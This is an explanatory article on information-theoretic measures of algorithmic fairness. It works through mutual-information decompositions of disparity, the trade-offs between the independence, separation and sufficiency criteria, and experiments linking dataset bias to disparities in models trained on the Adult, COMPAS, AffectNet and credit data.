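Total disparity is zero exactly when changing a person's group, with the hidden factors held fixed, would never change the decision. The part measured by I(Ŷ;A), the mutual information between decision and group, is visible disparity, and the rest is masked. For example, if an advertisement for a programming job reaches only skilled men and unskilled women, and half of each sex is skilled, both sexes see it equally often and there is no visible disparity. The total disparity is still 1 bit, the largest possible for two equal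 groups.

Their other examples show why the split between exempt and non-exempt disparity is difficult. In each one, sex and the hidden factors are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two employers add up a coding test, which is critical, and an aptitude test, which is not. At one employer sex raises the coding score, and at the other it raises the aptitude score. A further model subtracts a score for pure ability from a biased coding score, and what is left is simply the applicant's sex. The values below, in bits, follow from the definitions:

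| Example | Visible | Given the critical feature | Unique | Verdict of Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the coding test | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | Exempt |
| Bias in the aptitude test | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 | Non-exempt |
| Hiring on ability despite a biased coding test | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | No disparity |
| Advertisement to skilled men and unskilled women | 0 | 1 | 0 | Non-exempt |
| Subtraction that leaves only sex | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Non-exempt |

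The two employers have identical scores and identical visible disparity, but they get opposite verdicts only because the bias enters at different points. Conditional mutual information gives the wrong verdict on hiring by ability, and unique information gives the wrong verdict on the advertisement. Tracing causal paths fails in the subtraction example because sex influences the result only through the coding test, which is exempt. But the model extracts 1 bit about sex from a test that alone contains only 0.5 bits, so Dutta and colleagues argue that the test's exemption cannot cover all of that information.

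Their own measure gives the right answer in all of these examples. It assigns each hidden factor to either the group's side or the decision's side, calculates the unique information between the two sides that is not in the critical features, and takes the lowest value over all assignments. However, it requires the true causal model, including factors nobody has recorded. It also takes the list of critical features as given, so people must still make the moral and legal judgement about which factors are legitimate.

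### The impossibility result

Dutta and colleagues also list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have, and prove that no measure based on observed data alone can have all six. The measure should be zero if the group has no causal influence on the decision, and above zero if the decision contains unique information about the group. It should detect masked disparity of the kind in the advertisement example. It should equal the total disparity if no feature is critical, and zero if all features are. It should never rise when another feature becomes critical.

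Two companies are enough for the proof. Both record each applicant's sex and whether the applicant passed a coding test, and both use these two columns to decide whom to hire.

- At one company, the test is correct for women but gives the opposite result for men. The company knows this and reverses the men's results, so it hires exactly the able applicants. Sex has no influence on who is hired.
- At the other company, the test is correct for everyone, but the company reverses the men's results anyway. It hires able women and the men who can't do the job.

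If ability is equally common in both sexes, each combination of sex, test result and decision occurs as often at one company as at the other. Any measure computed from the records must therefore give both companies the same score, but the properties require a score of zero for one and a positive score for the other.

The theorem covers every measure in this field that uses only recorded data, including mutual information, conditional mutual information and the rate gap. More records wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show how the test relates to ability. An employer could find this out in other ways, such as by giving a sample of applicants a second test known to be accurate.

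It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Dutta and Hamman later described the examples behind the result as "non-faithful" causal models, in which influences cancel so exactly that a real causal connection produces no statistical dependence. They present unique information as a suitable measure for simpler cases, and they relax one of the original requirements so that, when no feature is critical, the measure has to equal only the visible disparity, not the total. This makes an observational measure possible because the measure no longer has to detect masked bias.

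Influences are unlikely to cancel exactly by chance, but people can make them cancel. A firm that has to report equal promotion rates has a reason to adjust its decisions until the rates match, and the promotion example shows that it can do so by promoting the wrong women. The assumption that influences don't cancel is therefore least reliable where someone has been trying to make the figures look equal.

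Later work applies the decomposition to narrower questions. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) considers cases where an auditor can't change a decision's inputs and observe the effect. It measures how much information about the group a single feature shares with the final decision. This can identify a feature worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the feature caused the disparity. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) uses the same parts to study conflicts between independence, separation and sufficiency. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) extends the approach from models to datasets.

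## What label–group dependence implies for a trained model

A model trained on labels that depend on the group can reproduce, reduce or increase that dependence in its predictions. The mutual information I(Y;A) determines which fairness criteria the model can satisfy together, but it doesn't limit how strongly the predictions depend on the group.

### The three criteria as quantities

Independence, separation and sufficiency each have a matching mutual information that is zero exactly when the criterion holds:

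- independence: I(Ŷ;A),
- separation: I(Ŷ;A|Y),
- sufficiency: I(Y;A|Ŷ).

In *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, Hertweck and Räz (2021) use these quantities to measure how far a model violates each criterion. They leave open what a value between zero and the maximum means morally.

The table below gives the three violations, in bits, for four models of the 900 people in the Adult table. One model copies every label. The other three are the earlier examples of separation (equal error rates), sufficiency (equally reliable predictions) and independence (equal shares predicted High). The last model predicts High for 120 men, all of whom have that label, and for 60 women, including all 33 who have it.

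| Model | Violation of independence | Violation of separation | Violation of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal error rates | 0.015 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Equally reliable predictions | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Equal shares predicted High | 0 | 0.062 | 0.097 |

### The identity that connects them

The chain rule explains the pattern in the table. It splits what the label and the prediction together reveal about the group, and it can start with either variable:

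I(A;Y,Ŷ) = I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ),

I(A;Y,Ŷ) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y).

The left sides are the same, so

I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y).

The violations of independence and sufficiency therefore add up to the label dependence plus the violation of separation. For the model that predicts High for equal shares of each group, 0 + 0.097 = 0.035 + 0.062. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) prove the identity in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* for any number of groups and classes, and for continuous variables. Of the four terms, only the label dependence, I(A;Y), does not depend on the model. Hertweck and Räz call it the "legacy" term.

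A model's violations of independence and sufficiency, measured as mutual information, always add up to at least I(A;Y). If I(A;Y) is above zero, a model therefore cannot satisfy both criteria or come arbitrarily close to doing so. For Adult, the two violations add up to at least 0.035 bits.

The identity also shows what follows when a model satisfies one criterion exactly:

- Under sufficiency, the predictions depend on the group at least as strongly as the labels do.
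- Under independence, the violation of sufficiency is at least as large as the label dependence.
- Under separation, the violations of independence and sufficiency add up to exactly the label dependence, so reducing one increases the other.

Separation and sufficiency can hold together, as they do for the model that copies every label. For imperfect models, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that they conflict under mild conditions. Take a group a whose labels differ from the overall distribution, and a prediction j that occurs in this group and among people with every label. If both criteria held, Bayes' rule would give, for every label k,

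P(Y = k | A = a) / P(Y = k) = P(Ŷ = j | A = a) / P(Ŷ = j).

The right side doesn't depend on k, so each label's share within the group would be the same multiple of its overall share. Shares add up to 1, so the multiple would have to be 1, and the group's labels would match the overall distribution after all. Earlier proofs covered only yes-or-no classification or required every combination of group, label and prediction to occur.

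This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. As Hertweck and Räz recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had received worse risk predictions than white defendants, which violates separation. The company that developed COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, a form of sufficiency. Later work showed that both claims were correct.

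Independence and separation conflict in a different way. Suppose the label is binary and separation holds. Let t be the share of people labelled High whom the model predicts High, and f the share of people labelled Low whom it predicts High. Then

prediction gap = (t − f) × label gap.

For the model with equal error rates, t is 0.8 and f is 0.1, so the prediction gap is 0.7 × 0.19, or 0.13. The prediction gap can be zero only if t equals f, which means the predictions are unrelated to the labels. A model that satisfies both criteria is therefore useless for predicting income. The formula also shows that when error rates are equal, the prediction gap cannot exceed the label gap.

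### The trade-offs in trained models

Hamman and Dutta, in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, trained neural networks on Adult with penalties for violating different criteria. In their version of the data, I(Y;A) is 0.037 bits. The violations below, in bits, come from adding up the parts into which they decompose the information about sex:

| Criteria penalised | Violation of independence | Violation of separation | Violation of sufficiency |
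|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Separation | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Sufficiency | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| All three | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 |

The identity holds in every row, apart from rounding. When Hamman and Dutta penalised all three violations, all of the label dependence became a violation of sufficiency. A binary prediction can come so close to both independence and separation only if it contains little information about income, so the two zeros in that row are not a success.

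Hertweck and Räz ran a similar experiment with logistic regression, a simpler model, on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. Penalising violations of independence also reduced violations of separation, and vice versa. Penalising violations of sufficiency had little effect, perhaps because ordinary training already brings a model close to sufficiency. They found no reliable way to improve separation and sufficiency together.

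However, independence and separation don't always improve together. In the table of four models, the violation of separation is 0 bits for the model that copies the labels and 0.062 bits for the one that predicts High for equal shares of men and women. A nearly perfect model has to introduce different errors for men and women to equalise these shares, whereas a model whose errors already differ may make them more alike by doing so.

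### How much dependence an accurate model inherits

If a model predicts every label correctly, its predictions inherit the label dependence exactly: 0.035 bits and a gap of 0.19 for Adult. A nearly perfect model must inherit most of it. The violation of separation is never negative, so leaving it out of the identity gives

I(A;Ŷ) ≥ I(A;Y) − I(A;Y|Ŷ) ≥ I(A;Y) − H(Y|Ŷ).

The last step holds because learning the group cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than remains once the prediction is known.

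This lower limit is of no use for Adult at ordinary accuracy. The model with equal error rates predicts 88% of the labels correctly but leaves 0.48 bits of uncertainty about them, so the limit is 0.035 − 0.48, or about −0.45 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so the limit is informative only when it is above zero. That would require a model more than 98% accurate, and typical neural networks reach about 85% on this dataset.

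Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a more useful limit, which concerns the errors a model must make to achieve equal rates. For a binary label and two groups,

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ label gap − prediction gap.

This is true because each wrong prediction changes the number of people predicted High in a group by one, so a group's predicted rate cannot differ from its labelled rate by more than its error rate. If the labelled rates are 0.19 apart and the predicted rates are equal, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.19, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.095 or more. The model that predicts High for 20% of each sex reaches the minimum total of 0.19, since it is wrong about 10% of men and 9% of women.

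Zhao and Gordon tested the limit on a version of Adult with a label gap of 0.197. They trained a network to predict income while a second network, the adversary, tried to guess people's sex from the first network's internal representation. A higher weight on the adversary penalised the first network more for revealing sex:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Prediction gap |
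|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The network's gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Further pressure to reduce the gap greatly increased the errors but barely narrowed it.

The theoretical limit constrains only models much more accurate than these, so it didn't prevent them from making positive predictions at equal rates for men and women. Even without an adversary, the error rates for the two groups added up to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197 that equal prediction rates require. Women are about a third of this dataset, so a model with equal prediction rates could in principle have an overall error of only 0.064, if it made all its errors on women.

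An "error" here is also only a disagreement with the recorded label. Hertweck and Räz give the example of two groups that use drugs at the same rate, but the police search one far more often. A model that accurately predicts arrests will be less accurate about drug use. Equalising its predictions across the groups could lower its accuracy against the arrest records while bringing the predictions closer to actual drug use.

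### Why predictions can depend on the group more than labels do

The naive Bayes classifier that Kamishima and colleagues describe turned a gap of 0.19 in the labels into one of 0.34 in the predictions, or 0.28 without the sex column. Both gaps are wider than the one in the labels, so the classifier's error rates must differ between men and women. Rearranging the identity gives a general condition:

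I(A;Ŷ) − I(A;Y) = I(A;Ŷ|Y) − I(A;Y|Ŷ).

A model's predictions depend on the group more strongly than the labels do exactly when the model violates separation more than it violates sufficiency. If a model satisfies separation, its predictions depend on the group at most as strongly as the labels do, but ordinary training doesn't enforce separation.

Kamishima and colleagues call it "underestimation" when a model is more unfair than its training data because it had too few examples to learn from. They measure it by the Hellinger distance between two distributions, that of label and group combinations in the data and that of the same combinations in the predictions. The distance has no sign, so it also rises when a model narrows the gap between groups.

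Not every model widens the gap. Zhao and Gordon's network without an adversary had a prediction gap of 0.189, slightly smaller than the 0.197 gap in its labels.

A model's predictions can differ between groups far more than the labels do, even when data is plentiful. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from applicants' degrees whether they will pass a hiring test. Of the men, 80% studied mathematics and 20% statistics, and the shares are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the gap between men's and women's pass rates is only 0.012. A model that minimises the number of errors predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap to 0.6. With equal numbers of men and women, the mutual information with gender rises from about 0.0001 bits for the labels to 0.28 bits for the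 predictions.

If the model instead reports probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the average for men is only 0.012 higher than for women. But the mutual information between output and sex is still 0.28 bits, because the applicant's degree can be inferred from the two probabilities just as well as from "pass" and "fail". Mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart the two outputs are. Turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision can greatly widen the gap in averages, but it can never increase the mutual information with the group.

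### A large prediction gap without label dependence

A model's predictions can differ greatly between groups even when the labels do not. Suppose a bank has 500 majority and 500 minority customers, and 40% of each group would repay a loan. The bank can tell from its records exactly which majority customers would repay, but its records of minority customers are blank. A model that minimises errors approves the 200 majority customers who would repay. It refuses all the minority customers, because each is more likely to default than to repay.

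The label dependence I(Y;A) is zero, but the approval rates are 40% and 0%, and I(Ŷ;A) is 0.24 bits. Separation is violated by 0.40 bits and sufficiency by 0.16, so the identity holds: 0.24 + 0.16 = 0 + 0.40. The bias comes entirely from the features, which predict the label in only one group. Balancing the labels across groups would not help, because they are already balanced.

Ashurst and colleagues use a similar construction in a proof, except that 60% of each group has the favourable label. The best guess for people with uninformative features is then the favourable label, so their group is better off. Which group gains therefore depends on whether the overall rate of favourable labels is above or below one half.

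The construction belongs to a theorem about when an optimal model will widen the gap. Ashurst and colleagues represent the data as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. At least one feature must meet two conditions:

- The graph allows the feature to be statistically dependent on the protected attribute.
- The feature helps to predict the label even when the model has all the other features.

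If no feature meets both conditions, at least one optimal model has no gap. If one does, every optimal model will widen the gap on some datasets that fit the graph. The graph alone doesn't show whether the real data are among them.

Some training methods make the best output equal to the probability of the favourable label. For these, a wider gap also requires that the model doesn't have the protected attribute and could predict better with it. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a music course whose final test is fair to both sexes but whose entry test fails 10% of talented women and no talented men. A model that predicts the final result from the entry test alone gives men an average probability 0.04 higher than women. If the model is also given each person's sex, the predicted probability of passing the final test rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the entry test,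 because they may still be talented. It falls slightly for women who passed the entry test, from 0.905 to 0.903, and the gap in averages disappears.

Giving a model the protected attribute can therefore make it fairer when the labels are fair. The naive Bayes gap was wider with the sex column than without it, but the theorem does not cover that case. It applies to optimal models that output probabilities, while the gap was measured on yes-or-no predictions from a method that makes a crude assumption about the features.

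Ashurst and colleagues also generated random models that met their conditions, 1,000 for each kind of training. The optimal predictions widened the gap by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models when training minimised the number of errors, and in 16% when the outputs were probabilities.

A narrower gap can also hide a new unfairness. In another of their examples, reviewers value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and deduct one for women. A model that sees only the degree learns to give mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4, because most mathematicians are men and most statisticians are women. The gap between the sexes falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now penalises everyone with a statistics degree, including the men, although no reviewer deducted points for the degree.

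### The ceiling set by the features

The dependence between features and group does set a ceiling. The chain rule again gives two ways to split the information, this time with the features X in place of the label:

I(A;X) + I(A;Ŷ|X) = I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;X|Ŷ).

A model that sees only X has no other source of information about the group, so I(A;Ŷ|X) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, and therefore

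I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(X;A).

This is the data-processing inequality, which Gupta and colleagues used for their representations. It holds for every model and training method, as long as the protected attribute is not among the features. In the bank example, a blank record shows that a customer belongs to the minority, so I(X;A) is 1 bit. The predictions carry 0.24 bits about A, below that limit, although the labels carry none.

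The ceiling is usually far above the actual I(Ŷ;A), because a table with many columns can reveal a person's group almost completely. For example, Adult has a relationship column with the values "Husband" and "Wife", and other columns, such as occupation, add weaker clues. If the features fully reveal sex, the ceiling is the entropy of sex, which is 0.918 bits in Adult. A yes-or-no prediction reaches that ceiling only if it matches sex perfectly, for example by being High for every man and Low for every woman. Even a model that predicts High for 24% of people, all of them men, has an I(Ŷ;A) of only 0.16 bits.

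A model also need not use all the information about the group that its features contain. In the earlier example of applicants' test scores and heights, the model that used only the score had an I(Ŷ;A) of zero, although the heights made I(X;A) positive. A high I(X;A) therefore shows only that a model's predictions could depend strongly on the group.

The ceiling becomes useful when developers alter the features to reveal little about the group, as Gupta and colleagues did. Zhao and Gordon show that this raises a lower bound on the model's error. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the label gap minus the total variation distance between the groups' altered features. If the altered features have the same distribution in both groups, that distance is zero, and the error rates of any model trained on them add up to at least the full label gap.

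### Training with these quantities

Researchers now use the three quantities as training penalties as well as measurements. Monnier and colleagues train models to minimise

prediction error + η × mutual information,

where η sets the weight of the penalty. The mutual information can be the violation of independence or a related quantity. One option is the dependence between prediction and group among people labelled High only. Another is the dependence between the group and whether a prediction is correct.

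One experiment divided the people in the Adult dataset into 20 groups by sex and race and penalised I(Ŷ;A). As the penalty increased, the sum of the absolute differences between each group's predicted rate and the overall rate fell from 1.10 to 0.54 and then 0.19, while accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.827 and then 0.788. A rule that predicts Low for everyone is right about 76% of the time, so the most heavily penalised model beat that rule by only about a third as much as the least penalised one did. A rival method reduced the sum to 0.021, but its accuracy of 0.760 was no better than the rule's.

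The choice of quantity to penalise matters. In another experiment, Monnier and colleagues penalised only differences in accuracy between eight groups. Accuracy became more equal, but the gaps in predicted rates narrowed only slightly. Among people labelled High, the groups' chances of a correct prediction became less equal.

In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) studies the trade-off between separation and usefulness. Xu measures usefulness by I(Ŷ;Y), the information that predictions give about the labels, and violations of separation by I(Ŷ;A|Y). The Pareto frontier is the curve showing the highest usefulness possible at each level of violation. A developer can combine two models by choosing between them at random for each person and recording the choice, which gives a weighted average of their usefulness and of their violations. If developers may do this, each further equal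 reduction in the violation requires giving up at least as much usefulness as the one before.

Xu also proves that the trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. If the features are independent of the group among people with the same label, and every label occurs in every group, then no model that satisfies separation can be more useful than the best model without access to the protected attribute. His results on Adult fit this pattern: a network without the sex column had a violation close to zero, while a network with it was more useful but violated separation.

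However, leaving out the protected attribute does not guarantee separation. The naive Bayes classifier without the sex column had a gap of 0.28, which is too wide for a model with equal error rates. Xu's result and the music course also support opposite choices because they concern different goals. An optimal model that is given the protected attribute and outputs probabilities satisfies sufficiency, and its outputs have the same gap in averages as the labels. By the identity, any violation of separation then adds to the dependence between its outputs and the group.

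How much usefulness a model loses as it approaches separation depends on the dataset. On Adult and COMPAS, the usefulness of Xu's models declined gradually. On a dataset from a bank's marketing campaign, it fell steeply near zero violation, so allowing a very small violation preserved most of the usefulness. Xu also tested the method on US census records with 20 occupations as labels and nine racial groups, which shows that it isn't restricted to yes-or-no labels. But the main version of this dataset has only 2,576 records for 180 combinations of occupation and race, about 14 per combination, so the results are less certain.

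On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, several competing methods seemed to satisfy separation only after Xu converted their probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. Among people with the same label, the probabilities still depended on the protected attribute. Testing only the yes-or-no predictions can miss this dependence, which matters if a developer gives the probabilities to someone who will choose a different cut-off.

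## Experiments linking dataset measures to disparities in trained models

In theory, a model's predictions can depend on group membership much more or much less than the labels in its training data do. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have trained models on datasets with known amounts of bias and compared each dataset's bias measures with the disparities in the resulting model.

### Controlled bias in photographs of faces

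In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues trained 198 models on altered versions of AffectNet, the set of face photographs labelled by emotion. They first discarded photographs until men and women were equally common within each emotion, and made a separate version that balanced five racial groups in the same way. From these they drew smaller datasets with a chosen amount of bias, in three series:

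- One group's share changed equally in all emotions, which alters representation but leaves emotion and group independent.
- The group's share changed only among happy faces.
- The group's share rose among angry faces and fell among sad ones, or the reverse.

With two attributes and 11 levels of bias, this made 66 designs, each repeated three times. All the datasets for one attribute had the same size and mix of emotions, so these couldn't explain differences between the models trained on them. The researchers trained a ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on each dataset and tested every model on the same 3,488 photographs.

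They measured label–group dependence by Cramér's V and compared it with seven measures of disparity in the models. All seven rank correlations were above 0.53. The highest was 0.7, with a version of the demographic parity difference that gives every true emotion equal weight, so it isn't affected if the men in the test photographs are angry more often than the women. A model that recognised every emotion correctly would score zero. The measure therefore reflects disparity that the model adds, whereas the ordinary gap in prediction rates also includes any gap in the labels.

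The study used entropy only to measure representation, through Shannon evenness and the effective number of groups, and did not test mutual information. Mutual information would rank these datasets in nearly the same order as V, so its rank correlation with disparity should be similar.

Over all the designs, the measures of representation had almost no correlation with the models' disparities, with every value between −0.15 and 0.15. This is partly because, in two of the three series, representation changed little while bias in particular emotions produced large disparities. Within the series that changed only representation, the highest correlation was 0.83, but this was for a measure that compares group shares directly with equal shares, not for an entropy. Shannon evenness correlated weakly because it jumps when a group disappears from the dataset. Without the designs that had missing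 groups, it behaved much like the other measures of representation, and its correlation with differences in recall (the share of faces with a given label that the model recognises) rose to about 0.7. That result rests on only nine designs for each attribute.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a disparity, and even the order was sometimes wrong. V was higher when only happy faces were biased than when angry and sad faces were biased in opposite directions, but by most measures the models showed more disparity in the second case. Mutual information would have put the two cases in the same wrong order. Based on the class sizes, it reaches 0.30 bits for gender in the series with biased happy faces but only 0.15 bits in the series with biased angry and sad faces.

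Bias in the training data also made the models less accurate. The test photographs were much less biased than the training data, so a model that had learned an artificial link between gender and emotion made more mistakes on them. This does not contradict the trade-off between fairness and accuracy that Zhao and Gordon proved, which applies when accuracy is measured against labels whose rates differ between groups.

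This experiment again used demographic groups predicted by FairFace. On several datasets, the software is at least 92% accurate for gender but only about 75% accurate for race, so the results for race are less certain. The most extreme designs, in which every happy face belongs to one gender, are far more biased than AffectNet.

### When removing fewer women does more harm

An earlier experiment shows why representation and dependence have such different effects. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) made 88 biased datasets from AffectNet, each with about 117,000 photographs, and again trained a ResNet50 three times on each. They changed the share of women across all emotions in some datasets and in a single emotion in others.

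The table below compares three of the most extreme designs. The entropies and mutual information follow from the class sizes, and the last column shows how far women's recall fell below men's.

| Women missing from | Entropy of gender (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emotions | 0 | 0 | 0.24 for "angry", 0.06 on average |
| "Angry" only | 0.997 | 0.057 | 0.44 for "angry" |
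| "Neutral" only | 0.940 | 0.227 | 0.69 for "neutral" |

A model trained only on men's faces recognised angry women better than a model whose training data included thousands of women but no angry ones. The first model probably learned what anger looks like on men, which carries over fairly well to women. The second could learn to treat a woman's face as evidence against anger, because doing so improves accuracy on its training data.

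An analyst who relied on the entropy of gender would choose the wrong dataset. Entropy is at its minimum for the dataset without women and close to its maximum for the one that lacks only angry women. Mutual information ranks these two correctly, but it predicts the size of the recall gap poorly. It is four times as high in the third design as in the second, while the recall gap is only about one and a half times as wide.

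Mutual information can be low even when a rare emotion is heavily biased. "Disgust" makes up 1.5% of the photographs, so removing all the women from it produces only 0.015 bits of mutual information. Yet when the researchers biased "disgust" or another uncommon emotion as strongly as possible, the recall gap for that emotion reached 0.2 to 0.5. An analyst can find such bias more easily with pointwise mutual information.

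### Group balance as a warning sign in credit data

In *Detecting Discrimination Risk in Automated Decision-Making Systems with Balance Measures* (2021), Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano of the Polytechnic University of Turin tested whether imbalance between groups in a dataset can be used to predict unfairness before anyone trains a model. They used records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, with default on the next payment as the label and level of education as the protected attribute. They changed the sizes of the education groups to produce 2,500 versions of the data, ranging from equal groups to groups that each had twice as many people as the next. They then trained a logistic regression on 70% of each version and tested it on the rest.

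They calculated four measures of balance, all scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal groups:

- the Shannon index, which is Shannon evenness with empty groups included in the count,
- the Gini index, based on the chance that two random people belong to different groups,
- the Simpson index, based on the same probability but on a different scale,
- the imbalance ratio, which divides the size of the smallest group by that of the largest.

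Mecati and colleagues expected better balance to go with smaller disparities. All the rank correlations were negative, but they were weak, ranging from −0.02 to −0.10. The Shannon index had the strongest correlations overall, with −0.09 for the rate gap in predictions, −0.08 for the gap in true positive rates and −0.10 for the gap in false positive rates. The researchers concluded that balance can reveal a risk of unfairness, noting that nearly all the correlations were statistically significant. But with 2,500 datasets, even a correlation of 0.04 is significant. A correlation of 0.10 means that balance accounts for about 1% of the variation in the disparity ranks, which is too little to be useful as a warning.

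One reason is that these measures don't depend on which group is small. The researchers tried six ways of assigning the same set of sizes to the education groups. The balance measures hardly changed, but the disparities did change, especially when the sizes were very unequal. The measures also ignore the labels.

Balance mainly affected the largest disparities, which became smaller as balance improved. The average disparity was highest in the most unbalanced datasets and about the same in all the others. Some of these differences may be measurement noise, because the test data had the same small groups as the training data, and a rate based on a few people can be far from its true value by chance.

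The group later looked for a level of balance above which a model's disparity is likely to stay below a chosen value (Mecati, Adrignola and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Imbalance Thresholds in Input Data*). They used seven datasets on credit, income, school grades, drug use and heart disease, and four types of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and nearest neighbours. In total they trained 41,600 models to find the thresholds, then tested the thresholds on new random variations of the same seven datasets. The thresholds were accurate on average but sometimes gave false alarms. Because the test used variations of the same datasets, it doesn't show whether a threshold would work on data from another bank or country.

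Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable*, used the Taiwanese records again to study combinations of sex and education. The Shannon indexes for sex and education separately explained 88% of the variation in the index for the eight combined groups. Disparities for the separate attributes explained only 39% to 63% of the variation in disparities between the combined groups, depending on the fairness criterion. An audit of each attribute separately can therefore miss some of the disparity between combined groups. This time the researchers found moderate negative correlations between balance and disparity, though disparity did not always fall steadily as balance improved.

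They also measured the balance of groups combined with the label, such as "women who defaulted". This improved the detection of unfair predictions for only some pairs of measure and criterion. The Shannon index of such a combination is the joint entropy of label and group divided by its maximum. Dependence between label and group lowers the index, but so does a rare label or a small group. In the Adult table, the index is 0.84, and it would be 0.85 if sex and income were independent, so dependence accounts for very little of the imbalance it detects. Calculating mutual information separately avoids this problem.

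In a doctoral thesis covering the Turin studies, Mecati states that how well balance predicts discrimination depends on the context, the dataset's domain and the choice of measures.

### Taking the model into account

A measure of the dataset alone gives the same value whether a developer plans to use a simple model or a powerful one. In *DispaRisk*, Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala (2024) propose a measure that depends on the type of model. Their measure is based on *usable information*, a version of mutual information that counts only the information a given family of models can extract.

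For features X, protected attribute A and a family of models V, usable information is

I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|X).

H_V(A|X) is the lowest average surprise about the group that any model in the family can achieve given the features, and H_V(A) is the lowest without them. If the family contains every possible model, usable information equals I(X;A), the upper limit on how much the predictions can depend on the group. Usable information can be much lower for a limited family. For example, if sex were the exclusive-or of two independent columns, a linear model could extract no information about sex from those columns, but a neural network could extract all of it.

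To estimate usable information, the researchers train models of the chosen type to predict the group and measure how well they do. They then train other models of the same type to predict the label and compare the results. The table shows the usable information in nats and the gap in predicted rates for a linear model and for a small neural network:

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Information, linear | Gap, linear | Information, network | Gap, network |
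|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.185 | 0.132 | 0.317 | 0.176 |
| Dutch census (sex) | 0.060 | 0.186 | 0.099 | 0.196 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.042 | 0.199 | 0.046 | 0.211 |
| Taiwanese credit (sex) | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

In every dataset, the neural network could extract more information about the group than the linear model could, and its predictions had a wider gap. It was also more accurate, so a developer choosing between the two on accuracy alone would get the wider gap. The pattern was similar on CelebA, where the label was blond hair and the protected attribute was gender. A linear model had 0.22 nats of usable information and a gap of 0.10, while a ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, had 0.62 nats and a gap of 0.19.

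Usable information about the group doesn't work for ranking datasets by risk. A network can extract almost seven times as much of it from Adult as from COMPAS, but the gap between groups is wider in COMPAS. The measure ignores the label, so it can't show whether information about the group would help a model predict the label. It is better suited to comparing types of model on one dataset.

Vasquez and colleagues also apply the measure to individual columns. In COMPAS, a small network can extract 0.026 nats of information about race from the number of previous offences, more than from any other column. This column is also the best predictor of reoffending, at 0.061 nats, and the other columns can't replace it. Removing it would reduce the information about race but also make the model much less useful.

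### Reweighing

If label–group dependence causes disparities in models, removing it from the training data should reduce them. Reweighing is a simple way to remove it without changing or deleting any records. Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, cite a 2011 paper by Kamiran and Calders for the method. Each record gets the weight

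w(a,y) = p(a) p(y) / p(a,y),

which is the number of people expected in its cell under independence, divided by the actual number. For the Adult table the weights are:

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, High | 180 | 142 | 0.79 |
| Men, Low | 420 | 458 | 1.09 |
| Women, High | 33 | 71 | 2.15 |
| Women, Low | 267 | 229 | 0.86 |

During training, reweighing multiplies the penalty for a mistake about a high-income woman by 2.15 and for a mistake about a high-income man by 0.79. The weighted table still has 600 men, 300 women and 213 High labels, but 23.7% of each sex has the High label, so the mutual information between sex and label is exactly zero. Each weight equals 2^(−PMI), where PMI is the pointwise mutual information in bits, so reweighing cancels the PMI of every cell.

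Equal weighted label rates across groups do not guarantee equal predictions, because the weights don't remove the dependence between the group and the other features. In the earlier example of a hiring test taken by mathematicians and statisticians, a gap of 0.012 in the labels grew to 0.6 in the predictions. With equal numbers of men and women, reweighing reduces the dependence between group and label to zero, but 50.6% of the weighted records of mathematicians are still passes. The best prediction for a mathematician is therefore still "pass", and the gap in predictions remains 0.6.

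In the example of the bank with blank records for minority customers, the repayment rates are already equal, so reweighing sets every weight to 1 and the model's decisions don't change.

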